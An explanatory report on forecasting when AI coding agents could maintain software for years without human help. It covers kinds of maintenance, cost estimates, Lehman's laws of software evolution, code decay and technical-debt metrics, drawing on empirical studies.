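# Forecasting When AI Agents Can Maintain Software Indefinitely Without Human Help

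## What would it mean for an agent to maintain software indefinitely?

Software maintenance is the work of changing a program after people have started to use it. Programs need changes because users find faults, operating systems and payment services change, and customers ask for features the first version lacked. *SWEBOK v4* (2024), a standard reference guide to software engineering, also counts monitoring and user training as maintenance. AI systems have mostly been used to change code, and they can now make many such changes from start to finish. It is less clear whether they could keep doing so for years with nobody correcting them, and forecasting when they could requires first defining what counts as maintaining software indefinitely.

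### Repositories, tests and pull requests

A small company that runs a website for booking tennis courts might keep its code in a repository, which stores the current code and the full history of changes. The repository also holds automated tests, short programs that run the software and check the results. One test might book a court for six o'clock and check that the site refuses a second booking for the same hour. To change something, a developer edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version. A server then builds the program and runs the tests on the proposed change, a process called continuous integration. Finally, a colleague reads the new code and approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it.

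Large companies add further checks. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change at Meta also goes through in-house user testing and a limited trial release before full deployment, and that engineers watch the logs afterwards.

Much of this apparatus exists to catch regressions, which are behaviours that worked before a change and fail after it. Rerunning every test on a major system takes so much time and effort that maintainers usually rerun only some of them, and behaviour that nobody thought to write down has no test. Reviewers catch some of the regressions that tests miss, and users find the rest.

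### The four kinds of maintenance

Engineers traditionally sort maintenance into four kinds, and the booking site will need all of them sooner or later.

- Corrective maintenance fixes a fault that someone has found. Two members click at the same second, the site gives both of them the same court, and a developer closes the gap.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps the software working when its surroundings change. The payment company retires its old interface, so the site has to use the new one.
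- Perfective maintenance improves software that already works. The calendar page takes four seconds to load and a developer gets it down to one.
- Preventive maintenance removes a fault before it does harm. A developer notices that the date code will fail on 29 February and corrects it in the autumn.

The current international standard separates out a fifth kind, additive maintenance, for sizeable new features, and a sixth, emergency maintenance, for temporary fixes that keep a system running until a permanent one is ready.

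Repairing faults is usually the smaller part of maintenance. *SWEBOK v4* puts enhancement and adaptation at over 80% of the work. *A longitudinal study of development and maintenance* (Davidsen and Krogstie, 2010) surveyed 67 Norwegian organisations and found that 24% of maintenance effort went on corrections, 19% on adaptation, 30% on new functionality and 27% on other improvements. The split varies a good deal with the software, and the same paper cites an analysis of three open-source products in which corrections made up 53%. An agent that only fixed reported bugs would therefore cover roughly a quarter to a half of the work.

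### How much of the cost is maintenance?

Maintenance is usually said to account for 60 to 80% of a system's lifetime cost. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeats that range as established fact, and O'Reilly's *The 60/60 Rule* gives an average of 60% with a spread from 40 to 80%. The evidence is thinner than this repetition suggests. *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset* (Minkiewicz) reports that the share is generally believed to be 65 to 85%, but that very few studies have examined it. One early source is *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978), which drew on questionnaire replies from 69 of 120 organisations. Its abstract mentions figures as high as 75–80% and describes them as rough estimates.

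The share attributed to maintenance depends heavily on what is counted. Koskinen (2015), in *Software Maintenance Costs*, lists published shares from over 50% to over 90%, some of them fractions of staff time, some of information-system budgets and some of all software costs. In the Norwegian survey, maintenance took 35% of all the work that the IT departments did. For the same organisations in the same year, the share is 66% if running the systems and helping users are left out, and 74% if user support is instead counted as maintenance.

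In a dissenting analysis, Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) combined two data sets on IBM mainframe software and estimated about 0.81 units of maintenance for each unit of development, or roughly 45% of the total. Most applications in the data are retired early and need little maintenance, while a few last a long time and need a great deal. Software still in use at any moment overrepresents these long-lived applications, so about 79% of the applications under maintenance will cost more to maintain than they cost to build. The analysis assumes that each application's maintenance cost is the same every year, which the post acknowledges is a weak point.

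The textbook range is doubtful for software as a whole but more believable for software that stays in use. Software in use is what matters here, because nobody needs an agent to maintain a program that its owner has switched off.

### What an agent does with one request

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits, runs and tests code by itself in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model receives the request and a list of tools, such as searching files or running a command. If it returns a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool and sends the output back to the model. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer.

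Suppose someone asks for a booking site to "let members cancel up to an hour before play". This is one maintenance event, meaning one requested change to existing software. The agent searches the repository for "cancel", opens the two files it finds, edits a time limit and runs the tests. One test fails because it was written for the old one-day limit. The agent reads the error, updates the test, reruns all the tests and returns the edited files with a short summary. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the usual workflow, in which a person then checks the result.

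That last step matters because the model decided when to stop. It could check its work against the existing tests and any it chose to write, but if none of them covers refunds on late cancellations, the loop can end with those refunds broken. Researchers imitate this gap by grading the agent's work with hidden tests, which are automatic checks the agent never sees.

Real maintenance events are often small. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 300 of them from the histories of 50 Python projects. The median request was 24 words long, and the developers' own solution typically changed 17 lines in a single file, excluding tests.

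### One long job and a thousand small ones

Discussions of AI progress rely heavily on the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A long time horizon is probably necessary for unattended maintenance, but the two are different properties.

Someone who builds the booking site in one forty-hour job can reverse any decision until the last hour, and one inspection at the end settles whether the job succeeded. Maintenance has no such end point. Nobody knows the requests in advance, and users depend on each change as soon as it goes live. Each change also builds on the last one, including its mistakes, and the reasons for earlier decisions are lost unless someone recorded them. Chen and colleagues point out that a brittle hard-coded fix and a clean, extensible one can pass the same tests, and that the difference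 shows only when the code has to change again.

Small error rates also add up. If each change succeeds 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the chance of making a thousand changes without a mistake is about one in 23,000. No human team manages that either, but software keeps working because somebody notices and repairs the damage.

### Three conditions in place of "indefinitely"

Nobody can observe an indefinite run. An agent that has looked after a system for two years might fail in the third. But if maintenance is heading for collapse, something measurable ought to be getting worse along the way, so three conditions can stand in for the word:

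1. The chance that a change fails does not rise as changes accumulate.
2. The cost of a change does not rise as changes accumulate.
3. Repair of broken behaviour outpaces new breakage.

A change fails if it breaks something or does not deliver what the request asked for. The condition on failure needs a comparison, because later requests may be harder. Chen and colleagues ran 20 models through up to 20 rounds of changes, and regressions became more frequent over the rounds for 12 of them. They guess that the easy requirements were handled first. Pan and colleagues control for difficulty by running the same later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when working on top of their own changes. This gap isolates the effect of the earlier changes, and to meet the condition, it must not keep widening.

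Cost means model usage, computing and elapsed time per change of comparable difficulty. Without this condition, an agent could keep its failure rate level by doubling its spending every year. Koskinen cites studies from the 1980s in which human maintainers spent about half their time just understanding the code. An agent that starts afresh on each event has to repeat that work every time, and the work may grow with the codebase. Falling AI prices could hide this growth, so the comparison has to hold prices fixed.

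The condition on repair concerns the backlog, which is the number *B* of behaviours that are currently broken. Each change adds some breakages to *B* and removes others. *B* stays within bounds if the average change repairs more than it breaks whenever *B* exceeds a tolerable level. Two rates describe this process more coarsely. The break rate is the chance that a change to a healthy codebase leaves earlier behaviour failing or the request unfinished, and the repair rate is the chance that a change to a broken codebase leaves it healthy. A steady failure rate is not enough if the repair rate is close to zero. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, two-thirds of the codebases that agents had built up already failed tests of earlier work, and only 1.9% of the events that started from such code ended with every test passing. The agents could not see those tests and were not asked to fix old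 failures, so the 1.9% measures incidental repair. Agents told to look for old failures might do far better.

These conditions may be too strict, since software that people maintain does not obviously meet them. According to Lehman's laws, a set of generalisations about how programs evolve, complexity grows unless someone works to reduce it. Organisations also give up on their systems fairly often. The Norwegian respondents were replacing 13% of their main systems at the time of the survey. Those systems were seven years old on average, and the burden of maintaining them ranked near the top of the reasons for replacing them. Seven years is therefore a reasonable practical reading of "indefinitely" for ordinary business software. At one change per working day, that is roughly 1,750 changes. By comparison, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) follows a single agent change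 and one more built on it, and Pan and colleagues follow three in a row.

### What people may still supply

Maintaining software "without human help" means that the agent makes the code do what it should. People still decide what the system should do, since somebody has to want the software.

| What a person does | At the booking site | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes requests | Asks for a waiting list | Yes |
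| Provides money | Pays for servers and model usage | Yes |
| Grants access | Issues a key for the payment service | Yes |
| Carries legal responsibility | Answers to members and regulators for their data | Yes |
| Reviews code | Reads a pull request and sends it back | No |
| Debugs | Traces the double booking to a faulty line | No |
| Rescues the architecture | Redesigns a database that the agent has tangled | No |

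Some human input is hard to classify as help or not. A member who writes "you charged me twice" is making a request, but a developer who writes "you add the fee before and after tax" has done the debugging. An owner who tries out each change and complains until it works is reviewing the agent's work, so a fair test would count follow-up complaints as well as code reviews. Formal approval counts as review if the signer regularly sends work back. If the law requires the signature and the signer never sends work back, it belongs with legal responsibility.

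The agent itself needs upkeep, and some of that work counts as human help. When Mockus and colleagues evaluated RACER, Meta's agent for finding and carrying out clean-up work, they subtracted the engineering time spent building and maintaining RACER from the time it saved. Writing special instructions to steer an agent around one system's weak spots is help with that system, whereas improving a general agent that serves thousands of systems is like improving any other tool that owners pay for.

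How much work counts as unaided depends heavily on how much human help the definition allows. Engineers made no edits to 35% of the RACER-initiated changes that landed in Meta's codebase, so about a third of those changes already count if the definition allows a quick human approval. None of them count under the definition in the table, because a person reviewed every change before it landed.

The threshold can leave out the work of running the software, such as backup, recovery and system administration, as the ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) maintenance standard does. The separation is a little artificial, because the quickest fix for a bad change is often to restore the previous version, and a person who does that has helped the agent maintain the software.

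### Size and criticality

An agent could maintain one system indefinitely and fail at another, and results on small projects are weak evidence about large ones. Half of the projects that Pan and colleagues used have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and they left out any project with more than 150,000. Koskinen cites a 1994 figure of 35 million lines across all the systems of an average Fortune 100 company. In *Problems in application software maintenance*, Lientz and Swanson (1981) surveyed 487 organisations and found that human maintainers had more trouble with product quality and programmer effectiveness in older and larger systems.

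How much failure an owner can accept depends on how critical the software is. If one change in a hundred leaves a fault and the owner makes a change every working day, two or three faults a year reach users. A tennis club can apologise to its members by email, but the same faults in a payroll system would leave people unpaid, and in software that calculates drug doses they would be unacceptable. Organisations already treat critical software differently. *SWEBOK v4* notes that the authority to approve a change can depend on how critical the item is, and that companies that outsource maintenance typically do so for systems that are not essential to their core business.

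A forecast therefore has to specify the kind of system and the kind of work as well as the year. Mockus and colleagues call full autonomy "unrealistic for many software tasks today" but achievable for a bounded class of maintenance. They chose perfective clean-up because it has clear metrics and loose deadlines, and the software usually keeps working without it. Corrective work on a live payment system has none of these advantages.

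## What do Lehman's laws predict, and do they hold?

The claim that each change to a program makes the next one harder goes back to research on a single operating system. In 1968 IBM asked Meir Lehman to investigate how its programmers worked. As Godfrey and German (2013) recount in *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws*, the programmers were measuring their productivity in lines of code per day, and it was rising, but Lehman thought that productivity over the product's whole lifetime had probably gone down.

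He and a colleague, Laszlo Belady, analysed about 26 releases of OS/360, the operating system of IBM's mainframes. The data covered the system's size in modules (the units into which programmers divide code), the number of modules changed, release dates, staff time and cost. Individual figures fluctuated, but on average some measures grew smoothly and others stayed roughly constant, though no manager had aimed for either. The system's size followed a smooth curve with a small ripple for about twenty releases. After one very large release, growth became erratic and IBM split the system into two successors.

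Lehman presented three of these regularities as laws in a 1974 lecture at Imperial College London, and Lehman (1996) listed eight in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*. He and his co-authors later explained that they used "law" as social scientists do, for a tendency that has exceptions.

### Which programs the laws cover

At first Lehman applied the laws only to large programs, but programs of similar size could behave quite differently. By 1980 he had stopped using size and instead sorted programs into three types.

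An S-type program is derived from a fixed specification. A program that lists every way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another is either right or wrong, whatever happens in the world. A P-type program addresses a problem that is easy to state but takes too much computation to solve exactly. The rules of chess are fixed, for instance, but no computer can search every game, so programmers keep improving an approximation.

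An E-type program, such as the tennis club's booking site, is part of some human activity. It has to change when the activity does, and installing it changes the activity. For example, once members can book from their phones, they book earlier, and soon the club wants a limit on how far ahead they can reserve a court. Lehman's laws apply only to E-type programs, which include most of the software that organisations pay to maintain. A coding exercise with a fixed specification and a complete set of tests is closer to S-type, so success on such exercises is weak evidence that an agent can maintain software.

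### The eight laws

| Law | In plain words | First stated |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | A program in use must keep changing, or its users become less and less satisfied | 1974 |
| II. Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more complex and harder to change, unless someone works to prevent it | 1974 |
| III. Self-regulation | Growth and similar measures keep returning to a steady trend | 1974 |
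| IV. Conservation of organisational stability | The organisation gets through work at about the same rate throughout the program's life | 1978 |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | A release can add only as much as developers and users can absorb | 1978 |
| VI. Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining features to keep its users satisfied | 1991 |
| VII. Declining quality | Quality appears to fall unless someone keeps adapting the program to its surroundings | 1996 |
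| VIII. Feedback system | Many interacting feedback loops, involving users, developers and managers, drive and limit the program's development | 1996 |

The dates come from *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), which traces every version of the laws. The sixth law began as a footnote in 1991 and received its full wording in 1996. In his 1997 list, Lehman dates the fourth, fifth and sixth laws to 1980 and notes that he had described the feedback idea as early as 1974.

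### How one change makes the next one harder

Suppose the booking site began with the rule that one member pays for each court. The club then asks for split payments in doubles matches. The quickest solution is to add a special case to the payment page, another to refunds and a third to the treasurer's monthly report. When the club later asks for a junior discount, the developer has to find all three places and work out what a refund means when one of the four players is a junior. Each change worked when the developer made it, but it also added connections between parts of the program that every later change has to account for.

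A developer could instead spend a day moving all the payment rules into one place. Members wouldn't notice any difference, but the next payment change would be small again. Lehman called work on new features progressive and this kind of upkeep antiregressive. A team with limited time has to split it between them, and skipping the upkeep always makes the current month look better.

Some of the damage comes from early assumptions that turn out to be wrong. The designers of one telephone switching system assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place. When mobile phones arrived, later developers had to make changes that cut across the original design. Such changes are hard, and they make further changes hard too.

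The law of declining quality predicts a second problem. Even a site that nobody touches serves its users less well each year, because its surroundings change. Adapting the site requires changes that degrade its structure, as described above.

The law of increasing complexity is hard to refute because it includes the exception "unless someone works to prevent it." If complexity stays flat, a defender can say that someone must have restructured the code. A fair test has to measure that work, or at least the effort that comparable changes take over time, and most studies have measured neither.

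### Why growth should slow down

Lehman thought that opposing feedbacks governed a program's growth. Satisfied users ask for more features, which drives growth. A bigger program is harder to understand and has more faults, so more of the budget goes to repairs and less to features. Growth slows while developers consolidate, then picks up again. Lehman interpreted the ripple in OS/360's growth curve as a sign of this cycle, and thought the erratic final releases may have resulted from one burst of growth too large for the system to absorb.

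Władysław Turski, a collaborator of Lehman's, turned the idea into a formula. If *S* is the size of the system in modules and *E* is a constant that stands for the effort behind each release, then

*S*(next release) = *S*(this release) + *E* / *S*(this release)²

A system that adds 100 modules per release when it has 1,000 modules will add only 25 when it has 2,000. The square is plausible because the number of possible pairs of modules grows roughly with the square of the number of modules. Over the long run, the formula implies that reaching twice the size takes about eight times as many releases in total.

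Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, using data from Fastwire, a financial transaction system that the British firm Logica had installed at about a hundred sites. They used 21 releases from five years, during which the system grew from 977 to 2,699 modules. A curve with *E* estimated from only the first six releases missed the actual size by an average of about 75 modules across all 21, or roughly 3% of the final size.

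That is a good fit from very little data, but it supports the laws less strongly than it appears to. A straight line fitted to all 21 releases did about as well, so the data could not show whether growth was slowing. Lehman and colleagues preferred the curve partly because no system can grow forever at a constant rate. They also inferred rising complexity from the curve's shape without measuring it. On this basis they counted five laws as supported (the first, second, fourth, sixth and eighth) and left self-regulation and familiarity open. They had no data on declining quality. Later FEAST work reported support for every law except increasing complexity, which it could not confirm for lack of data.

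### Open-source projects that kept accelerating

Open-source software gave researchers outside industry complete histories to study. In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Godfrey and Tu (2000) examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They found that its growth had been speeding up for years, even though it had more than two million lines of code. They had expected growth to slow as the kernel became larger and more complex.

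Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected that Godfrey and Tu had counted lines of code over calendar time, whereas he had counted modules per release. The objection to lines of code looks weak, because Herraiz and colleagues cite comparisons across thousands of systems in which different measures of size gave similar results. They also describe a finer analysis of Linux in which the accelerating curve was a series of straight segments. Growth became linear after version 2.5, around when the project changed how it made releases.

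Linux was not the only exception. In a 1988 doctoral thesis, Pirzada compared several branches of the Unix operating system and found that only the commercial one slowed down as the laws predicted, while the academic branch was accelerating. Koch later fitted growth curves to 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge and found that about 40% accelerated, most of them large projects with many contributors. Many of the projects that seemed to obey the laws had been abandoned, and an abandoned project stops growing whether or not its code is complex.

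Godfrey and German offer a convincing explanation for Linux's growth. More than 60% of its source code consists of device drivers, each of which lets the kernel work with a particular piece of hardware. Drivers are mostly independent of one another and communicate with the rest of the kernel through a narrow interface, so a thousand more of them add a lot of code but few connections. Turski's formula treats all modules alike, and it fails when a system can grow by adding mostly independent modules.

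These results don't show whether changes were getting harder, because a project that attracts more contributors can grow faster even as each contributor's work becomes more difficult. Accelerating growth means that increasing complexity and a constant work rate can't both hold, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

### Do changes actually get harder?

Researchers with access to the telephone switching system could study this more directly because they had records of individual changes. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues) defines decayed code as code that is harder to change than it should be, in cost, time or quality. "Than it should be" allows for changes becoming harder because the requests did. The system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it over fifteen years, but the analysis covers only one subsystem, with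 about 100 modules and 27,000 recorded changes.

The chance that a change touched more than one file fell at first, while developers were still building the subsystem, then rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. In 1988 the modules formed two clear groups, and developers usually changed a module together with others from its own group. The groups had mostly merged by the end of 1989 and had disappeared by 1996.

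The number, size and date of a module's past changes best predicted its future faults. Large recent changes counted most, and each change's weight fell by about half every year. Module size and standard complexity measures did not improve the predictions once the model included this history.

The evidence is mixed. Eick and colleagues acknowledge that the subsystem's growth may explain some of the wider spread of changes. They found no sign of dramatic, widespread decay, and developers were still adding features after fifteen years.

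*Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (Graves and Mockus, 1998) gives the most useful estimate for the same switching system. A change begun a year later than an otherwise similar one took about 20% more effort, with a plausible range of 5% to 39%. The data covered 2,794 changes by eleven experienced developers over 45 months. Time sheets recorded each developer's total hours per month but not the hours spent on each change, so Graves and Mockus had to estimate them. They first split each month evenly among the changes a developer had open, then fitted a model that predicted effort from a change's size, purpose, developer and date. They adjusted the split to match the predictions and repeated the process until the estimates stopped changing.

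For business software, "indefinitely" in practice means about seven years. Over that period, a 20% annual increase makes a change about 3.6 times as expensive. The low and high ends of the range give 1.4 and 10 times. An owner could live with a 1.4-fold increase but would probably replace the system before the increase reached tenfold.

The estimate is based on one system and eleven people, and the date term includes the effect of anything else that changed over those years, such as experienced developers taking on harder requests. When seven of the developers rated a sample of their own changes, the model's estimates distinguished the hard changes from the rest, but not the easy from the medium. Despite these limits, the estimate is better evidence on increasing complexity than any growth curve, because it concerns the effort needed to make a change.

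### Which laws have held up

Herraiz and colleagues reviewed four decades of research and tabulated nine main tests on open-source software. The counts below come from their entries for each law.

| Law | Tests in support | Tests against | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | 9 | 0 | Well supported |
| VI. Continuing growth | 9 | 0 | Well supported |
| II. Increasing complexity | 1 | 8 | Mixed: mostly rejected in open source, supported by the telephone data |
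| III. Self-regulation | 3 | 5 | Mixed |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | 3 | 5 | Mixed |
| IV. Organisational stability | 2 | 7 | Mostly rejected in open source |
| VII. Declining quality | 1 | 3 | Hardly tested |
| VIII. Feedback system | 1 | 1 | Hardly tested |

Some of these verdicts are partial, and one test of the familiarity law counts both for and against it because the law held for Linux's minor releases but failed for its major ones. The tests also overlap, since Godfrey and Tu conducted two of the nine and several include Linux.

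The laws of continuing change and continuing growth have a perfect record partly because of selection. Researchers study active projects, and a project that has stopped changing no longer counts as E-type software. Even so, nobody has produced a widely used program that its users were happy to leave unchanged for decades, so a forecast can safely assume that users will keep requesting changes.

The eight verdicts against increasing complexity deserve less weight than the count suggests. Five come from studies that measured only size and found that growth did not slow down. The fine-grained Linux analysis did measure cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. The average fell over time because developers kept adding small, simple functions, which can happen while the most complex functions stay just as complex. Herraiz and colleagues conclude that in open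 source later changes are not more difficult, but the studies they review support a weaker conclusion, that any extra difficulty did not stop successful projects from growing.

The law of declining quality is hard to test because results depend on how quality is measured. Reported defects in open-source projects tend to increase, which fits the law, but a composite maintainability score for Linux improved. The feedback law describes how development works and makes few testable predictions.

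### Limits of people and limits of code

The law of organisational stability is the least likely to apply to coding agents. It reflects how slowly companies hire, train and coordinate staff, but an owner can double the number of agents in an afternoon. Godfrey and German had already argued that the third, fourth and fifth laws reflect an era of stable in-house teams and expensive scheduled releases. Open-source projects departed from that pattern well before agents did.

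How the familiarity law applies to agents is less clear. Human developers build up knowledge of a system over months and lose it when the code changes too fast. An agent that starts afresh on every request has no such knowledge to lose, but it can take in only a limited amount of text during one job. The limit on growth per release then becomes a limit on how much code one change can require the agent to understand. A new Linux device driver would fall well within that limit, but a change to a tangled payment system might not.

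Self-regulation relied partly on human limits. Developers got tired, budgets ran out, and managers paused new work to clean up the code. An agent will start on the next feature whatever state the code is in, so an agent-run system could outgrow its structure, as OS/360 may have done. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a position paper without data, argues that agents quickly drift from a system's design while people's capacity to review stays fixed. If nobody reviews the code, only failing tests, rising costs and user complaints remain to slow its growth.

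Lehman's laws of continuing change and continuing growth describe pressures from users and their surroundings, so they apply whoever does the maintenance. If changes become easier to make, users may even request more of them.

Increasing complexity and declining quality have several causes, only some of which may be specific to human maintainers. Eick and colleagues list time pressure, low morale, staff turnover and programmers who cannot follow a more skilled colleague's code among the causes of decay, and agents might escape most of these. They also list unsuitable architecture and imprecise requirements, which would trouble any maintainer. In their data, the number of developers who had worked on a module had no effect on its faults once they accounted for its history of changes. This suggests that change itself is the cause, although strict programming standards may have hidden an effect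 of staffing. Early experiments with agents gave mixed results. Pan and colleagues found that agents did worse when building on their own earlier changes, while Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026), in *Everything but the Software*, found that a small program's earlier behaviour remained largely intact after agents added ten features.

### Three predictions for an agent-run system

1. **Requests do not dry up, and the code keeps growing.** Researchers can check this by counting maintenance events per month and tracking the size of the code. An agent therefore cannot reach a finished state in which its error rate stops mattering.
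2. **Without restructuring, comparable changes cost more and more.** The test is to give the same model matched requests after 10, 100 and 1,000 changes, and to record its usage and the number of files it touches. The human estimate of 20% a year may badly understate the speed. If wear depends on the number of changes, an agent that makes ten times as many changes as a human team would go through seven years of wear in about eight months.
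3. **Regular restructuring flattens the rise in cost, and stopping it brings the rise back.** The quantity to measure is the share of total effort that restructuring takes. If a constant share is enough, an agent could go on indefinitely at a steady price. If the share has to keep growing, upkeep will eventually crowd out the changes that users ask for.

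## Does technical debt slow later work, and can code metrics detect it?

Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, software gets harder to change unless someone restructures it. Programmers call the extra work caused by skipping this "technical debt." The term goes back to *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on building investment software.

Cunningham compared shipping the first version of code to borrowing money. The loan lets a team deliver sooner, and a prompt rewrite pays it back. Until then, he wrote, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt" (quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*). The principal is the work of the rewrite, and the interest is the extra time each later change takes because the rewrite has not happened.

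Cunningham meant debt that comes from learning rather than from careless work. As the WyCash team learned more about its subject, its existing code stopped matching its understanding. In C2 Wiki's *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham says the programmers would keep running into this mismatch unless they rewrote the program as if they had known all along what they were doing. The term now also covers deliberate shortcuts, as *Managing Technical Debt* describes. A maintainer, human or AI, who cannot foresee future requests cannot avoid debt in Cunningham's original sense.

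### How interest can outgrow the work

Suppose a change to the tennis club's booking site takes three hours to get working and a fourth to fit neatly into the existing design. A developer in a hurry skips the fourth hour every time. Each skipped hour adds six minutes to every later change, because the developer has one more special case to find and work around.

| Change | The work itself | Interest | Total with shortcuts | Total done carefully |
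|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 hours | 0 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 11th | 3 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 31st | 3 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 101st | 3 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours | 4 hours |

After 21 changes, the hurried developer has spent as many hours in total as a careful one. From the 32nd change on, the interest (the extra time caused by earlier shortcuts) exceeds the time needed for the change itself. If undoing a shortcut takes an hour and a half, the principal after 30 shortcuts is 45 hours. Undoing them all saves three hours on every later change, so the clean-up recovers the time spent on it within 15 changes.

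These numbers are illustrative, and the interest rate is steep. Interest reaches 20% of the work after six shortcuts, whereas the work needed to change the telephone switching system took about a year to grow by 20%. The example also assumes that every shortcut slows every later change. In practice, tangled payment code doesn't slow someone editing the calendar page, so the interest depends on which code the next requests change.

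Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, also thinks the loan comparison misleads people. Shortcuts speed up delivery only for a while, and Fowler expects them to stop helping within weeks, though this is part of what he calls a hypothesis.

### What the usual metrics count

Nobody can directly observe the interest on technical debt, because nobody knows how long a change would have taken in a better version of the same program. Researchers and tool makers instead measure properties of the code that they expect to correlate with high interest.

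The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It equals one plus the number of decisions in a function, which is a named block of code that does one job. This function works out the refund when a member cancels a court:

```python
def refund(booking, hours_left):
    if booking.cancelled:
        return 0
    if hours_left >= 24:
        return booking.price
    for player in booking.players:
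        if player.junior:
            return booking.price / 2
    return 0
```

The three `if` lines and the `for` loop, which checks on each pass whether any players remain, make four decisions, so the cyclomatic complexity is 5. Covering every branch takes at most five test cases. Some tools also count each "and" or "or" inside a condition, so scores from different tools may not match.

Cognitive complexity is a newer metric meant to measure how hard code is for a person to follow. It starts from zero and adds one for each break in the straight-line flow, plus one for each level of nesting around that break. The refund function scores 5 again, because the `if` inside the loop adds two. Four separate `if` statements in a row would also have a cyclomatic complexity of 5 but a cognitive complexity of only 4.

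Duplication is the share of code that appears elsewhere in nearly the same form. Duplicated code is risky because a developer may fix one copy and forget the others. *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* (Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner) counts a passage as duplicated when at least ten consecutive statements match, whatever the variable names. However, the paper cites an analysis of two systems in which up to 71% of the copies were judged harmless.

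Coupling is the number of dependencies between parts of a program. If the booking code calls the payment code, a change to payments may force a change to bookings. Tools can count a part's outgoing dependencies (the code it relies on) or its incoming ones (the code that relies on it).

The Maintainability Index combines several measures into one score, with higher meaning easier to maintain. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the debate*, give a common version:

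Index = 171 − 5.2 × ln(*V*) − 0.23 × *C* − 16.2 × ln(*L*)

*L* is the number of lines, *C* is the cyclomatic complexity, and *V* is the Halstead volume, which comes from counting the operators and operands in the code. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 11.2 points, about as much as adding 49 decisions at 0.23 points each. Since *V* also grows with length, the index mostly measures size.

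### Do low-scoring files take longer to change?

In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) tried to measure the interest on technical debt in 39 commercial codebases. They scored 30,737 files with Code Health, a metric that runs from 1 to 10 (best). It lowers a file's score for code smells, which are patterns such as oversized functions and duplicated passages that programmers treat as warning signs. About 89% of the files were healthy, with scores of 8 or more, and 350 files, or about 1%, were in the lowest band, below 4.

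Tornhill and Borg estimated how long developers took to resolve an issue (a recorded bug or request) in each file. They measured from when someone marked the issue "in progress" to the last edit that referred to it. The average was 5.4 days for healthy files and 12.2 days, or 124% longer, for files in the lowest band. Files in the middle band took 78% longer than healthy ones. Files in the lowest band also had 15 times as many recorded defects as healthy ones, 3.7 per file compared with 0.25.

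The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the gap is doubtful. CodeScene sells Code Health, Tornhill works there, and the codebases came from CodeScene's customers through a confidential selection procedure. Borg has since joined the company.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for file length or issue difficulty, and the worst files in a codebase may be the ones that handle its hardest problems. Tornhill and Borg found that Code Health correlated with issue time much more strongly than the number of added lines did (−0.58 compared with 0.13), but the number of added lines is not the length of the file. They accept that cause could run the other way, with frequent defects and rushed repairs lowering code quality. They also cite earlier work by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, who measured debt by counting rule violations and found no effect on the time to resolve issues, although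 that time included waiting in the queue.

Surveys suggest smaller averages. Tornhill and Borg cite a study by Besker and colleagues in which developers repeatedly reported how much time they lost to technical debt, which averaged 23% of their working hours. That would make work take about 30% longer than it would without the debt. Two other estimates are 36% and 42% of developers' time. All three depend on people's judgment of how fast the work would have gone in better code.

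Few teams repay their technical debt systematically. Tornhill and Borg cite research in which only 7.2% of organisations tracked it methodically, and a study of the video game industry in which developers knew about their debt but rarely repaid it.

### How much of the signal is just size?

Long files take longer to read, contain more decisions and leave more room for mistakes, so almost any metric that grows with length will seem to predict problems. The usual check is partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after accounting for a third. If complexity and repair time rise together only because both rise with length, the partial correlation is close to zero. According to *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), El Emam and colleagues found that once they controlled for size, most metrics in a standard set were no longer associated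 with faults.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues directly measured the time developers spent maintaining code. They used four Java systems that different companies had built to do the same job. After two years, all four needed updating because their underlying platform had changed. Six hired developers each did three maintenance tasks on one system and repeated them on another, while an editor plug-in recorded the time they spent on each file.

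Sjøberg and colleagues found that, after adjusting for file size and number of changes, none of the 12 code smells they studied was associated with significantly more maintenance effort, and one was associated with less. File size and number of changes accounted for almost all the variation their model explained.

This result probably understates the harm from debt. Copying and pasting makes files longer, and tangled code may make developers edit it more often. Holding length and edits constant removes this harm from the comparison along with the irrelevant differences between files. Sjøberg and colleagues' practical advice still holds, since shrinking the code would help whether or not the smells themselves matter.

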